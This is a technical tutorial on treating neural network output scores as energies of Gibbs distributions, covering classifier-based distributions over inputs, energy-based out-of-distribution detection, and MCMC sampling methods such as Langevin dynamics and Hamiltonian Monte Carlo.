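# Neural Network Scores as Energies: Gibbs Distributions and Sampling for Explanation and Generation

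## Energies, Gibbs distributions and what they ask of a network

A trained neural network turns inputs into numbers. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixels of a photograph, returns a score for each category and predicts the category with the highest score. People usually run such a network on inputs they already have. Sampling instead starts from one of the scores, such as the one for "starfish", and draws new inputs at random, with higher-scoring inputs coming up more often. Researchers study these samples to learn what the network responds to, and in some cases the samples are themselves usable images, DNA sequences or text. The mathematics and most of the vocabulary come from statistical physics, but readers don't need to know the physics.

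### From scores to probabilities

A network's output score, or logit, for a class or unit is the raw number it gives before any conversion to probabilities. We write s(x) for the output score of an input x. An energy is also a number attached to each input, but more probable inputs have lower energy, so the usual choice is E(x) = −s(x). *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) treats energy as a measure of how well several things, such as a picture and a label, go together, with small values for a good match.

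A Gibbs distribution (many authors say Boltzmann distribution) converts energies into probabilities with an exponential:

p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(s(x)/T) / Z

The factor p₀ is the reference distribution over inputs, which the score reweights. *A Tale of Three Probabilistic Families* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2018) gives two common choices: white noise, in which every pixel is drawn independently from a bell curve, and the uniform distribution over a bounded range. The temperature T sets how strongly a high score counts. The partition function Z is the sum (or integral) of the numerator over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one.

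Nobody can compute Z for a realistic network. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels per channel, can take so many forms that their number has more than 360,000 digits, and Z has a term for each. Fortunately Z is the same for every input, so it cancels from comparisons. Under a uniform reference, the ratio of two probabilities is

p(x) / p(x′) = exp((s(x) − s(x′))/T)

and at T = 1 an input that scores one point higher is about 2.7 times as probable. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, which is why *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) stresses that only relative energies matter. Multiplying every score by two does change things, and has exactly the effect of halving the temperature. Since, as LeCun and colleagues point out, energies come in arbitrary units, T = 1 has no special standing unless something in the training has fixed the scale.

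The recipe asks little of the network. It needs a single finite number for every input, and the sum or integral in Z has to converge. With pixel values confined to a range, convergence is automatic. Without limits on the inputs it can fail, because the logit of an ordinary network may keep rising along a straight line for ever. A white-noise reference usually cures this. Dai, Lu and Wu (2014), in *Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the resulting energy, at T = 1, as

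U(x) = −s(x) + |x|²/(2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The squared length of the input eventually outgrows any score that rises in proportion to the length.

In the formula for U, the reference p₀ also contributes to the energy. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives the general rule that any reference can be moved into or out of the energy without changing the distribution. Samples therefore depend on both the network and the reference, and the same logit with a different p₀ gives different samples.

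The Gibbs distributions described so far are over inputs, with the network's weights held fixed. *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) instead sets out to count the states of a Gibbs distribution over the weights, with training loss as the energy.

### Two things called "score"

The literature uses "score" for two unrelated quantities. Wu and colleagues call a classifier's output for category k the score for that category. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, use the term for ∇ₓ log p(x), which gives the direction in input space in which log probability rises fastest and how steeply it rises. "Score matching", which *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes as a way to avoid the partition function in training, takes its name from this second meaning. A plainer term for this gradient is "log-density gradient", which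 leaves "score" free for the network's output.

A Gibbs distribution links the two:

∇ₓ log p(x) = ∇ₓ s(x)/T + ∇ₓ log p₀(x)

Z drops out again because it does not depend on x. The first quantity is a single number for each input, and the second is a vector with as many entries as the input. Differentiating the network gives the first term in the expression for this vector.

### Why an exponential

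Many other rules would also turn high scores into high probabilities, and LeCun and colleagues concede that the choice of the Gibbs form may seem arbitrary. The standard defence is the maximum entropy argument. Suppose we require only that the average score under a distribution q equal some level a, higher than the average under the reference p₀. Many distributions meet this requirement, including some that put all their probability on a handful of inputs. From these we choose the one that departs least from p₀, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p₀). This is the average under q of log[q(x)/p₀(x)], and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. When p₀ is uniform, minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the entropy of q, which gives the argument its name.

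The derivation takes three lines. Attach a multiplier λ to the demand on the average score and a multiplier μ to the demand that probabilities add to one:

L = Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p₀(x)] − λ(Σ q(x)s(x) − a) − μ(Σ q(x) − 1)

Differentiate with respect to the probability of a single input, and set the result to zero:

log[q(x)/p₀(x)] + 1 − λs(x) − μ = 0

Then solve for q, letting the constants disappear into Z:

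q*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(λs(x)) / Z

This is the Gibbs distribution with λ = 1/T, and λ takes whatever value brings the average score to a. To see that q* really is the minimum, take any other q with the same average score. The logarithm of q*(x)/p₀(x) is λs(x) − log Z, which averages to λa − log Z under both distributions, and it follows that

KL(q‖p₀) = KL(q‖q*) + KL(q*‖p₀)

The first term on the right is positive unless q = q*, so every other distribution with the required averages is further from the reference p₀. Wu and colleagues compare the identity to Pythagoras's theorem and call the Gibbs form the minimal modification of p₀ that reproduces those averages.

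This argument depends on the choice of divergence. Dai and Du examine a broad family of alternatives and find that only the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives an exponential. The others give power laws, which either have heavier tails or assign probability zero to inputs beyond a cut-off. The argument also assumes a known value for a. A statistician can measure an average in data and fit λ to it. Someone who sets T = 1 for a trained classifier also fixes the average score, but without checking its value.

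### Score against number of inputs

*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) proves what happens at very high and very low temperatures T for a finite set of inputs with no reference distribution. As T goes to infinity, every exponential goes to one, so all inputs become equally probable. If we subtract the lowest energy from every energy, the weight of each input with a positive remainder goes to zero as T goes to zero, so the best-scoring inputs share all the probability equally.

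Between the extremes the outcome depends on how many inputs there are at each score. Group the inputs by score, and under a uniform reference

P(score = s) ∝ (number of inputs with score s) × exp(s/T)

Tobochnik and Gould (2007), in *Teaching statistical physics by thinking about models and algorithms*, write the same formula for physical energies. Their first factor is the number of states at each energy, called the density of states. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, estimate this density for trained classifiers. High scores are usually rare, so as the score increases, the first factor falls while the second rises, and their product has a peak. The peak is at the score where one more point divides the number of inputs by exp(1/T).

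Suppose an input is a string of 100 bits and its score is the number of ones. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such strings, and a string picked uniformly has 50 ones on average. Under the Gibbs distribution at T = 1, each 1 in a string multiplies the string's weight by e. The bits remain independent, and each bit is a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.731. A typical sample therefore has about 73 ones, and more than 95% of samples have between 64 and 82.

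The string of 100 ones is the best input and also the most probable, some 530 billion times as probable as any particular string with 73 ones. But about 1.9 × 10²⁴ strings have 73 ones and only one has 100, and the chance of drawing that one is 0.731¹⁰⁰, or roughly one in 40 trillion. The most likely number of ones is 73. At T = 1, each added one makes a string e times as probable, so a higher count is more likely only if the number of strings falls to no less than 1/e, or 0.368, of its previous value. Going from 72 ones to 73 leaves 0.384 times as many strings, which is above that threshold, and going from 73 to 74 leaves 0.365 times as many, which is below it.

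| Temperature | Average number of ones | Chance that a sample is all ones |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 50 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 2 | 62.2 | 2.6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 1 | 73.1 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.5 | 88.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.2 | 99.3 | 0.51 |

Even at T = 0.5, where samples average 88% ones, the maximiser appears about three times in a million draws. Longer inputs make it rarer. With 150,000 bits, about as many as the 224-by-224 colour image has values, T must fall to about 0.08 before half the samples are the maximiser.

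### Typical samples and best inputs

The inputs that do turn up form what information theory calls the typical set. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) explains that this set contains the sequences whose log probability per symbol is close to the average, and that for long enough sequences it holds nearly all of the probability. In the 100-bit example at T = 1, the average of −log p is about 58, while the all-ones string has 31, so the string is far too probable to be typical. Continuous inputs behave in the same way. *Bayesian inference* (2024) shows with normal distributions in 30 dimensions that random draws look nothing like the mode, the point of highest density. For white noise, the mode is a flat grey image, which random draws never produce.

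The most probable item can also be a bad one, even when the model is perfect. In *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida (2024) imagines a model that predicts the next frame of a television picture sent over a faulty cable that replaces one frame in 1,000 with a black screen. If more than 1,000 proper frames are equally likely to come next, the black frame is the most probable one. A search for the most probable frame then returns black every time, while random sampling returns it once in 1,000. Yoshida cites a similar result from translation, a 2019 experiment in which Stahlberg and Byrne searched exhaustively for a model's most probable output and got the empty sentence for 51.8% of their test inputs.

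Evidence for images comes from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Karczewski and colleagues built a sampler that steers toward regions of high density. It produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which it took over, although the training data contained no cartoons. In practice, the ordinary sampler never returned images with such high likelihood. Diffusion models learn a density from data, whereas a classifier's logit is not a learned density, so for classifiers the result only illustrates how far the densest images can lie from the usual ones.

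A typical sample therefore shows something different from a best input. Activation maximisation searches for the single input that makes a chosen unit respond most, which shows how high the score can go and where. For the 100-bit score, that input is all ones. Sampling shows what inputs look like when their average score must reach a certain level and they otherwise stay as close as possible to the reference. For the 100-bit score, a typical sample is a disordered mix with more ones than zeros. The maximiser alone doesn't show that a score of 73 leaves the positions of the 27 zeros entirely open. Lowering the temperature brings samples closer to the maximiser.

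### Where the idea came from

Gibbs distributions over images are older than deep learning. Julian Besag in 1973, and George Cross and Anil Jain in 1983, used them to model texture as random fields, which are joint distributions over all the pixels of an image. Stuart and Donald Geman used such fields to restore degraded pictures in 1984. These early models linked only small groups of pixels and could hardly capture larger features. Texture modellers in the 1990s tried to overcome this limit. In *Minimax Entropy Principle and Its Application to Texture Modeling*, Zhu, Wu and Mumford (1997) worked with images of around 200 by 200 pixels, and often had just one example of a texture to learn from. They ran the example through a set of filters, recorded a histogram of each filter's responses, and took the maximum-entropy distribution that reproduced those histograms. Then they drew new textures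 from it and checked whether these looked like the original. In a 2006 tutorial, LeCun and colleagues described a much wider range of models as energy-based learning. They advised against computing a partition function when the task does not need one, as when choosing a label for a picture, which only requires comparing energies. In 2014 Dai and colleagues replaced the texture models' filter statistics with the output score of a classifier trained only to label photographs, and sampled images from the resulting distribution.

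## Turning a classifier's outputs into a distribution over inputs

A classifier with K categories computes K logits for each input, s₁(x) to s_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities for the labels:

p(y∣x) = exp(s_y(x)) / Σₖ exp(sₖ(x))

These probabilities describe the labels of an input that somebody has already supplied. To get a distribution over the inputs themselves, we have to decide which combination of the K logits counts as the negative energy. Researchers have made three different choices. At T = 1 they are:

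| Construction | Energy | Distribution over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One logit | −s_y(x) | p₀(x) exp(s_y(x)) / Z_y |
| All logits | −log Σₖ exp(sₖ(x)) | Σₖ exp(sₖ(x)) / Z |
| Softmax probability | −log p(y∣x) | p₀(x) p(y∣x) / Z′_y |

### One logit, all logits or the softmax

Dai and colleagues used one logit at a time. Each class y then has its own distribution p_y(x) and its own partition function, and all the classes share the reference p₀. Suppose that class y makes up a fraction ρ_y of the data. Bayes's rule recovers the label probabilities:

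p(y∣x) = exp(s_y(x) + α_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ(x) + αₖ), where α_y = log ρ_y − log Z_y

The last layer of a classifier normally includes an adjustable constant for each class, which can absorb α_y. The reference p₀ multiplies every term and cancels from the right-hand side, so an ordinary classifier fits this scheme equally well with any reference.

In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used all the logits together to define a joint distribution over inputs and labels, p(x, y) = exp(s_y(x))/Z, where the single partition function Z normalizes over all input-label pairs. Summing over the labels gives the distribution over inputs in the middle row of the table. Its energy is minus the LogSumExp of the logits. LogSumExp is a smooth approximation to the maximum, never below the largest logit and never more than log K above it. Dividing the joint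 distribution by this marginal gives back the softmax. They called this a joint energy-based model, or JEM, and trained it on images as well as labels.

For a fixed class, JEM's distribution p(x∣y) is the same as the one-logit construction with a flat reference. But the class frequencies can no longer be chosen separately, because each class's frequency is its share of Z. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) restores a reference distribution for text classifiers by subtracting each text's log probability under a separate "noise" model from the energy. It also tests a variant in which an extra output supplies the energy, so the logits are used only for classification.

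The third construction takes the negative log of the softmax probability as the energy. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for generating images that, in effect, starts from a random image and repeatedly follows the gradient that lowers the classification loss for a chosen label, adding noise at each step.

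At T = 1, the same distribution can be sampled without gradients by drawing an input from p₀, drawing a label from the classifier's probabilities for that input, and keeping the input if the label is y. If p₀ were the true distribution of photographs and the classifier's probabilities were accurate, the kept inputs would be a fair sample of photographs of class y. If p₀ is white noise, the kept inputs are white-noise images that happened to get the label y. If one noise image in 1,000 gets that label, no image can become more than 1,000 times as probable as it was under p₀, which is far too small an increase to make photographs likely. Producing recognisable pictures requires a better reference distribution or a much lower temperature.

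### Cross-entropy as a difference of two energies

The usual training loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which for an input x with correct label y is −log p(y∣x). Write E(x, y) = −s_y(x) for the energy of the pair and E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(sₖ(x)) for the energy of the input alone. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

−log p(y∣x) = −s_y(x) + log Σₖ exp(sₖ(x)) = E(x, y) − E(x)

The loss is never negative, because the sum inside E(x) includes the term for the correct label y. The loss approaches zero when that term makes up nearly all of the sum.

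If a two-class classifier assigns logits (2, 0) to an input whose correct label is the first class, then E(x, y) is −2 and E(x) is −log(e² + 1), or about −2.127, so the loss is about 0.127. For an input with the same label and logits (5, 3), the energies are −5 and about −5.127. The loss is unchanged because it depends only on the gap between the two energies. But both energies are 3 lower than for the first input, which would make the second input about 20 times as probable under JEM's marginal.

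### The same predictions with any distribution

The example generalises into the main objection to all this. Take any function g(x) whatever, and add it to every logit:

s̃ₖ(x) = sₖ(x) + g(x) for every k

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The predicted probabilities and the loss on every training example therefore stay the same, but the marginal over inputs changes from p(x) to a distribution proportional to p(x)exp(g(x)).

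Because g is arbitrary, we can choose it to make the marginal any distribution r(x) that is positive everywhere. Setting g(x) = log r(x) + E(x) makes the LogSumExp of the new logits equal to log r(x), so the marginal is r. The classifier's predictions are the same whether r makes photographs common and static rare or the reverse, so training on labels alone cannot distinguish between these distributions.

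We can show the effect on all the constructions with just three possible inputs, A, B and C. Their logits are (2, 0), (5, 3) and (0, 2), and the reference is uniform. We then subtract 3 from both logits of B.

| Input | Logits | Predicted probability of class 1 | All logits: p(x) | One logit, class 1 | Softmax, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | .881 | .045 | .047 | .468 |
| B | (5, 3) | .881 | .909 | .946 | .468 |
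| C | (0, 2) | .119 | .045 | .006 | .063 |
| *After the shift:* | | | | | |
| A | (2, 0) | .881 | .333 | .468 | .468 |
| B | (2, 0) | .881 | .333 | .468 | .468 |
| C | (0, 2) | .119 | .333 | .063 | .063 |

Before the shift, input B has 91% of the marginal probability. Afterwards, the three inputs are equally probable, although the classifier's predictions have not changed. The frequency of class 1 in the joint distribution also falls from 85% to 63%.

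Dai and colleagues had already noticed the freedom in 2014. They pointed out that it is the same as the freedom to choose a reference distribution: adding g to the logits has the same effect as multiplying p₀ by exp(g). Grathwohl and colleagues treated it as an opportunity, an "extra degree of freedom" in the logits that they could use to model the inputs. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes it in nearly the same words. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, drew a harsher conclusion. Individual logits and their gradients, they wrote, are "meaningless on their own". The gradient of a shifted logit is ∇s_y(x) + ∇g(x), and the second term can be anything. The gradient of the loss stays put. (Language models have the same freedom in their next-token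 logits.)

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with VGG19, a well-known image classifier, by altering it so that all the logits shift by an amount that does not depend on the class. The class probabilities stay the same. Heatmaps are supposed to mark the parts of a picture that matter for the prediction, but those computed from the altered logits highlight the upper left corner whatever the picture contains. Heatmaps computed from the softmax outputs are unaffected. A gradient-based sampler that used the altered logits would follow the same distorted gradients.

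The shift does not change the difference between two logits, which determines the ratio p(x∣y)/p(x∣y′) up to a constant. Training therefore provides information about how pictures of starfish differ from pictures of the other classes. A sampler also needs information about what all the classes have in common, such as the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and training does not provide it.

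The softmax construction is also unaffected by the shift, since it uses only the predictions, so its column in the table does not change. The one-logit column matches it after the shift because E(x) is then equal for all three inputs. The drawback of using only the predictions is that p₀ has to supply everything they leave out.

### What sets the shift in practice

An actual network has definite logits, and *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) explains what determines their common shift. The last layer of a classifier multiplies a vector of internal features by a weight matrix with one row per class. If we add the same number to every entry in a column of this matrix, all the logits shift by the same amount and the loss does not change. The gradient of the loss therefore has no component in that direction, so gradient descent leaves the sum of each column at its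 random starting value.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights a little at each step, changes this. Kunin and colleagues showed that the column sums then decay as exp(−λt), where λ is the strength of the decay and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The formula does not depend on the data. It matched their measurements on a VGG-16 network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, almost perfectly. At their learning rate of 0.1 and 100 passes through the data, λ = 0.0001 shrinks the sums by about a third and λ = 0.005 reduces them to nearly zero. The result applies to stochastic gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately, can change the sums in other ways.

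Suppose that weight decay has done its work and the logits of every input add up to zero. Averaging log p(k∣x) = sₖ(x) + E(x) over the classes then gives

E(x) = (1/K) Σₖ log p(k∣x)

With zero-sum logits, the energy of an input is the average log probability of its labels, which we can calculate from the predictions alone. In the three-input example, the zero-sum logits are (1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all three inputs are equally probable. So the shift in a trained network need not be extreme, but its value comes from the starting weights and the weight decay, neither of which contains information about how common an input is.

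Srinivas and Fleuret observed that logit gradients in ordinary networks are highly structured and often pick out sensible parts of a picture, although nothing in the loss requires this. They conjectured that ordinary training happens to bring the distribution implied by the logits closer to the real one. To test this, they trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with an added loss term that pulled the two distributions together, and the gradient maps improved. Pushing the distributions apart made the maps worse. These results are good evidence that a better implied distribution gives better gradients, but weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a distribution.

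### Unbounded inputs and changes of coordinates

The integral in Z can diverge when inputs are unbounded, and under a flat reference it always does if the logits sum to zero. The LogSumExp of K numbers that sum to zero is at least log K, so exp(−E(x)) is at least K everywhere, and its integral over an infinite space is infinite. The softmax construction also fails for at least one class, because the K label probabilities sum to one at every point. Their integrals therefore sum to the infinite volume of the space, so at least one integral is infinite and the corresponding class has no distribution.

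When the Gibbs weights defined by a classifier's logits don't have a finite integral over inputs, the usual fix is to multiply them by a Gaussian white-noise density. This amounts to subtracting |x|²/(2σ²) from every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Two classifiers with identical predictions can therefore differ in whether they define a distribution over inputs.

Densities also depend on how we write the input down. Suppose one file format records the brightness of a pixel as x, between 0 and 1, and another records z = x². The two contain the same information. But a density measures probability per unit of length, and squaring stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others:

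p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |dz/dx| = p_X(x) / (2x)

If the density is flat in x, then in z it is 5 at a brightness of x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at x = 0.9, so the density is nine times as high for dark pixels as for light ones. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 such values, so the density in z is 9 to the power of 150,528 times as high for a uniformly dark image as for a uniformly light one, although the two have equal density in x.

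*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that, under mild conditions, an invertible recoding of the inputs can make any continuous distribution uniform, so that no input has a lower density than any other. Another recoding can reverse the original ranking of inputs by density. Poor training is not the cause, since this happens even when the density model is exactly right. A perfect classifier, by contrast, would give the same labels before and after recoding.

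Correctly converting a density from one format to the other preserves the distribution and changes only how individual points rank by density. But people usually construct a Gibbs distribution by applying the recipe with a flat reference. Doing this separately in x and z gives two different distributions from the same classifier, because "flat" means something different in each. The problem is slightly smaller for digital images. With 256 discrete levels per channel, each image has a probability rather than a density, so renaming the levels changes nothing, although an engineer still had to choose how to space them.

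### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

So classification training does not require E(x) to mean anything. Whether it does in trained networks is an empirical question. One practical test is out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike those a network was trained on, such as a picture of a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) computed E(x) from an ordinary classifier and flagged any input whose energy exceeded a threshold. The method needs no sampling and, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes, no partition function. Recoding the input also doesn't affect the method, provided that the network still receives the same picture.

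The standard method at the time was to flag inputs whose largest softmax probability was low. Liu and colleagues compared this method with energy on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using six other image collections as the unfamiliar inputs. They set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed. The average was 51.04% for softmax and 33.01% for energy. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 80.41% and 73.60%.

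The gains varied across image sets. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 30.8% to 8.3% for one set of indoor and outdoor scenes, but only from 59.3% to 52.8% for textures. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one; guessing would score 50%. AUROC rose by only about one point on average, to 91.88%, and it fell for textures and house numbers.

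One pair of images shows how energy can help. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had softmax confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, which are hard to tell apart. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The two measures are related by

log maxₖ p(k∣x) = E(x) + maxₖ sₖ(x)

Familiar images tend to have a lower E(x) and a higher largest logit, so the two differences partly cancel in the sum. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on pictures of plant diseases, similarly explains that softmax normalises away the overall size of the logits, but energy keeps it.

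It is harder to explain why familiar images should have low energy. Liu and colleagues argued that training lowers their energy, because cross-entropy lowers the energy of the correct label and raises that of the others, and E(x) depends mostly on the correct label. This argument is not a proof, because the loss is E(x, y) − E(x), and a network can bring it arbitrarily close to zero while E(x) stays fixed or even rises.

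The argument works much better if the logits add up to zero. With two classes and logits (a, −a), raising a from 1 to 3 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.002 and lowers E(x) from −1.13 to −3.00. The classifier can then become more confident only by spreading the logits, which lowers the energy. Training spreads the logits for familiar images, and if the logits of unfamiliar ones stay closer together, energy will separate the two. Softmax confidence would separate them too, but it levels off near one while the energy keeps falling.

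The effect of temperature fits this account. Liu and colleagues computed −T log Σₖ exp(sₖ(x)/T) for values of T from 1 to 1,000 and found that higher temperatures made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to distinguish. At high T, this expression approaches −T log K minus the average logit, and the average is zero for every input when the logits sum to zero. The expression then no longer depends on the spread of the logits, which had helped distinguish the two kinds of image.

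Unfamiliar inputs need not have closely spaced logits. Liu and colleagues themselves cite a proof that common types of network can be arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Zhu and colleagues measured how E(x) changed during training on CIFAR-10. E(x, y) fell with each update, but the change in E(x) stayed around zero, and they concluded that classification does not optimise E(x) well. They measured this during adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, so the result is only indirect evidence against the explanation for ordinary classifiers.

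Successful detection is poor evidence that E(x) approximates the log density of the data, because better density models can be worse detectors. Liu and colleagues say that their energy is aligned with the density, but their own comparison suggests otherwise. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers, the energy of an ordinary classifier had an AUROC of .91, while the likelihood from JEM, which is explicitly trained to fit the distribution of images, had .67. Grathwohl and colleagues report .05 for Glow, which computes exact densities but nearly always gave the house numbers the higher density. Researchers still train energies as densities. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) uses such an energy, trained on a large collection of photographs called ImageNet, to detect unfamiliar images without class labels.

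We can also train the free part of the logits directly. Liu and colleagues added a training penalty for high energy on familiar images and low energy on images from a large outside collection. On CIFAR-10, the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones dropped from 33.01% to 3.32%, while the classifier's error rate stayed at about 5%. We would expect this from the objection, since the energies can change a lot without affecting the predictions.

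Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, attributed errors to the shift in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The leading detector averaged each node's energy with its neighbours', so one extreme value could distort several others. They penalised variation in the sum of the logits, which limits the shift, and variation in the logits' overall size. For unfamiliar data made by altering the links in three citation graphs, the share the detector missed fell by an average of 28.4 percentage points. They applied both penalties together, so we can't credit the whole improvement to controlling the shift.

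On recent benchmarks, plain energy is no longer a leading method. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, tested 15 existing detectors on four classifiers trained on ImageNet. Energy beat softmax confidence on the two convolutional networks and lost on the two transformers:

| Classifier | AUROC, energy | AUROC, softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 82.7 | 80.6 |
| RegNet (convolutional) | 92.1 | 87.1 |
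| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 70.7 | 79.8 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 77.3 | 81.5 |
| Average | 80.7 | 82.3 |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) also finds that the best score depends on the architecture. Energy performed best on MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, but the largest logit alone did better on Swin. Energy is also poor at detecting images altered to fool the classifier. When Gursoy and Mansard used such images as the unfamiliar inputs, energy's AUROC was between 55 and 70, though the attacks had not targeted the detector.

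CADRef, which uses the network's internal features, had the best average on unaltered images, at 87.1. GEN, which computes a kind of entropy from the predicted probabilities alone, averaged 86.2. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits does not change its GEN score, yet GEN beat energy by more than five points. Much of a classifier's information about unfamiliar inputs is therefore already in its predicted probabilities, and detecting these inputs does not require treating the logits as a density.

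## How the samples are drawn

Drawing inputs directly from a Gibbs distribution would require the partition function Z. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the need for Z by starting from some input and repeatedly making random changes to it. The rule for these changes ensures that, in the long run, the chain visits each input in proportion to its probability.

Such a rule needs only local information. Some algorithms use the ratio p(x′)/p(x) between a candidate x′ and the current input x, and others use the gradient of log p(x). Neither depends on Z, because Z is the same for every input.

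### Proposing and rejecting

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953 and 1970, has three steps:

1. From the current input x, propose a new input x′ at random, using any rule q(x′∣x) that could also produce the reverse move.
2. Compute the acceptance probability A = min(1, [p(x′) q(x∣x′)] / [p(x) q(x′∣x)]).
3. Move to x′ with probability A. Otherwise stay at x and count it again.

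For a Gibbs distribution with a flat reference, p(x′)/p(x) is exp((s(x′) − s(x))/T), which takes two runs of the network to compute. The q terms correct for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the reverse.

To see why the rule works, take the probability of being at x and then moving to x′:

p(x) q(x′∣x) A = min(p(x) q(x′∣x), p(x′) q(x∣x′))

Swapping x and x′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. So if the inputs already follow p, the probability of being at x and moving to x′ equals the probability of being at x′ and moving to x, and the distribution stays at p. A chain that can reach every input and doesn't move in a fixed cycle also approaches p from any start, though the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes.

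In the earlier example, the score of a 100-bit string is its number of ones, and T = 1. Suppose each proposal flips one random bit. The chain always accepts a flip from 0 to 1, because it raises the score, and accepts a flip from 1 to 0 with probability 1/e, or 0.368. At 50 ones, the next step adds a one with probability 0.50 and removes one with probability 0.18, so the count tends to rise. At 73 ones, both probabilities are 0.27, so the count no longer tends to rise. The chain settles around this typical count without computing how many strings have each score.

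Random proposals work badly for photographs. Most changes large enough to alter the picture noticeably lower the score, so the chain rejects them, and the changes it accepts are usually too small to alter the picture much. The network's gradient can guide the proposals toward higher scores.

### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics moves every pixel at once:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (ε²/2) ∇ₓ log p(xₖ) + ε zₖ

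Here zₖ is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each pixel. The gradient term pushes the input towards higher probability, and the noise keeps it from settling at a peak. A single number ε sets the size of both. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, note that under some regularity conditions the result follows p exactly in the limit as ε goes to zero and the number of steps goes to infinity.

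A finite ε causes an error in the long-run distribution, which we can calculate for a bell curve. If ε is half the curve's standard deviation, the variance of the samples is 7% too large. If ε equals the standard deviation, the variance is a third too large, and at twice the standard deviation the chain never settles. A distribution over images is wide in some directions and narrow in others, and the narrowest direction limits how large ε can be. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, found that an ε of about 0.015 worked for images of 32 by 32 pixels with values from −1 to 1.

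An accept/reject step removes this error. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm treats the Langevin update as a proposal and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. This requires the gradient at x′ as well as at x, because the reverse proposal is a Gaussian centred one gradient step from x′. A high rejection rate also indicates that ε is too large, whereas the unadjusted version keeps sampling from the wrong distribution with no such sign. Most work on images omits the adjustment on the grounds that the error is negligible when ε is small enough.

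### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Because the noise in Langevin dynamics changes direction at every step, the input wanders. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives it momentum. Dai and colleagues used this method to draw images from a classifier's logits. They treated the image x as the position of a particle, the energy U(x) as its potential energy, and added a momentum vector φ with kinetic energy |φ|²/(2m), where m is a mass. Each iteration goes as follows:

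1. Draw a new φ at random from a Gaussian with variance m.
2. Simulate the particle's motion for a fixed number of "leapfrog" steps of size η. Each leapfrog step changes φ by −(η/2)∇U(x), then x by ηφ/m, then φ by −(η/2)∇U(x) at the new position.
3. Accept the final position with probability min(1, exp(H − H′)), where H and H′ are the total energies U + |φ|²/(2m) at the start and the end.

At a temperature other than 1, U stands for the energy divided by T. Exact motion would conserve the total energy, so the chain would accept every proposal. The leapfrog steps conserve it only approximately, and the final accept-or-reject step corrects for the difference. With a mass of 1 and a single leapfrog step, the proposal is a Langevin update with ε = η.

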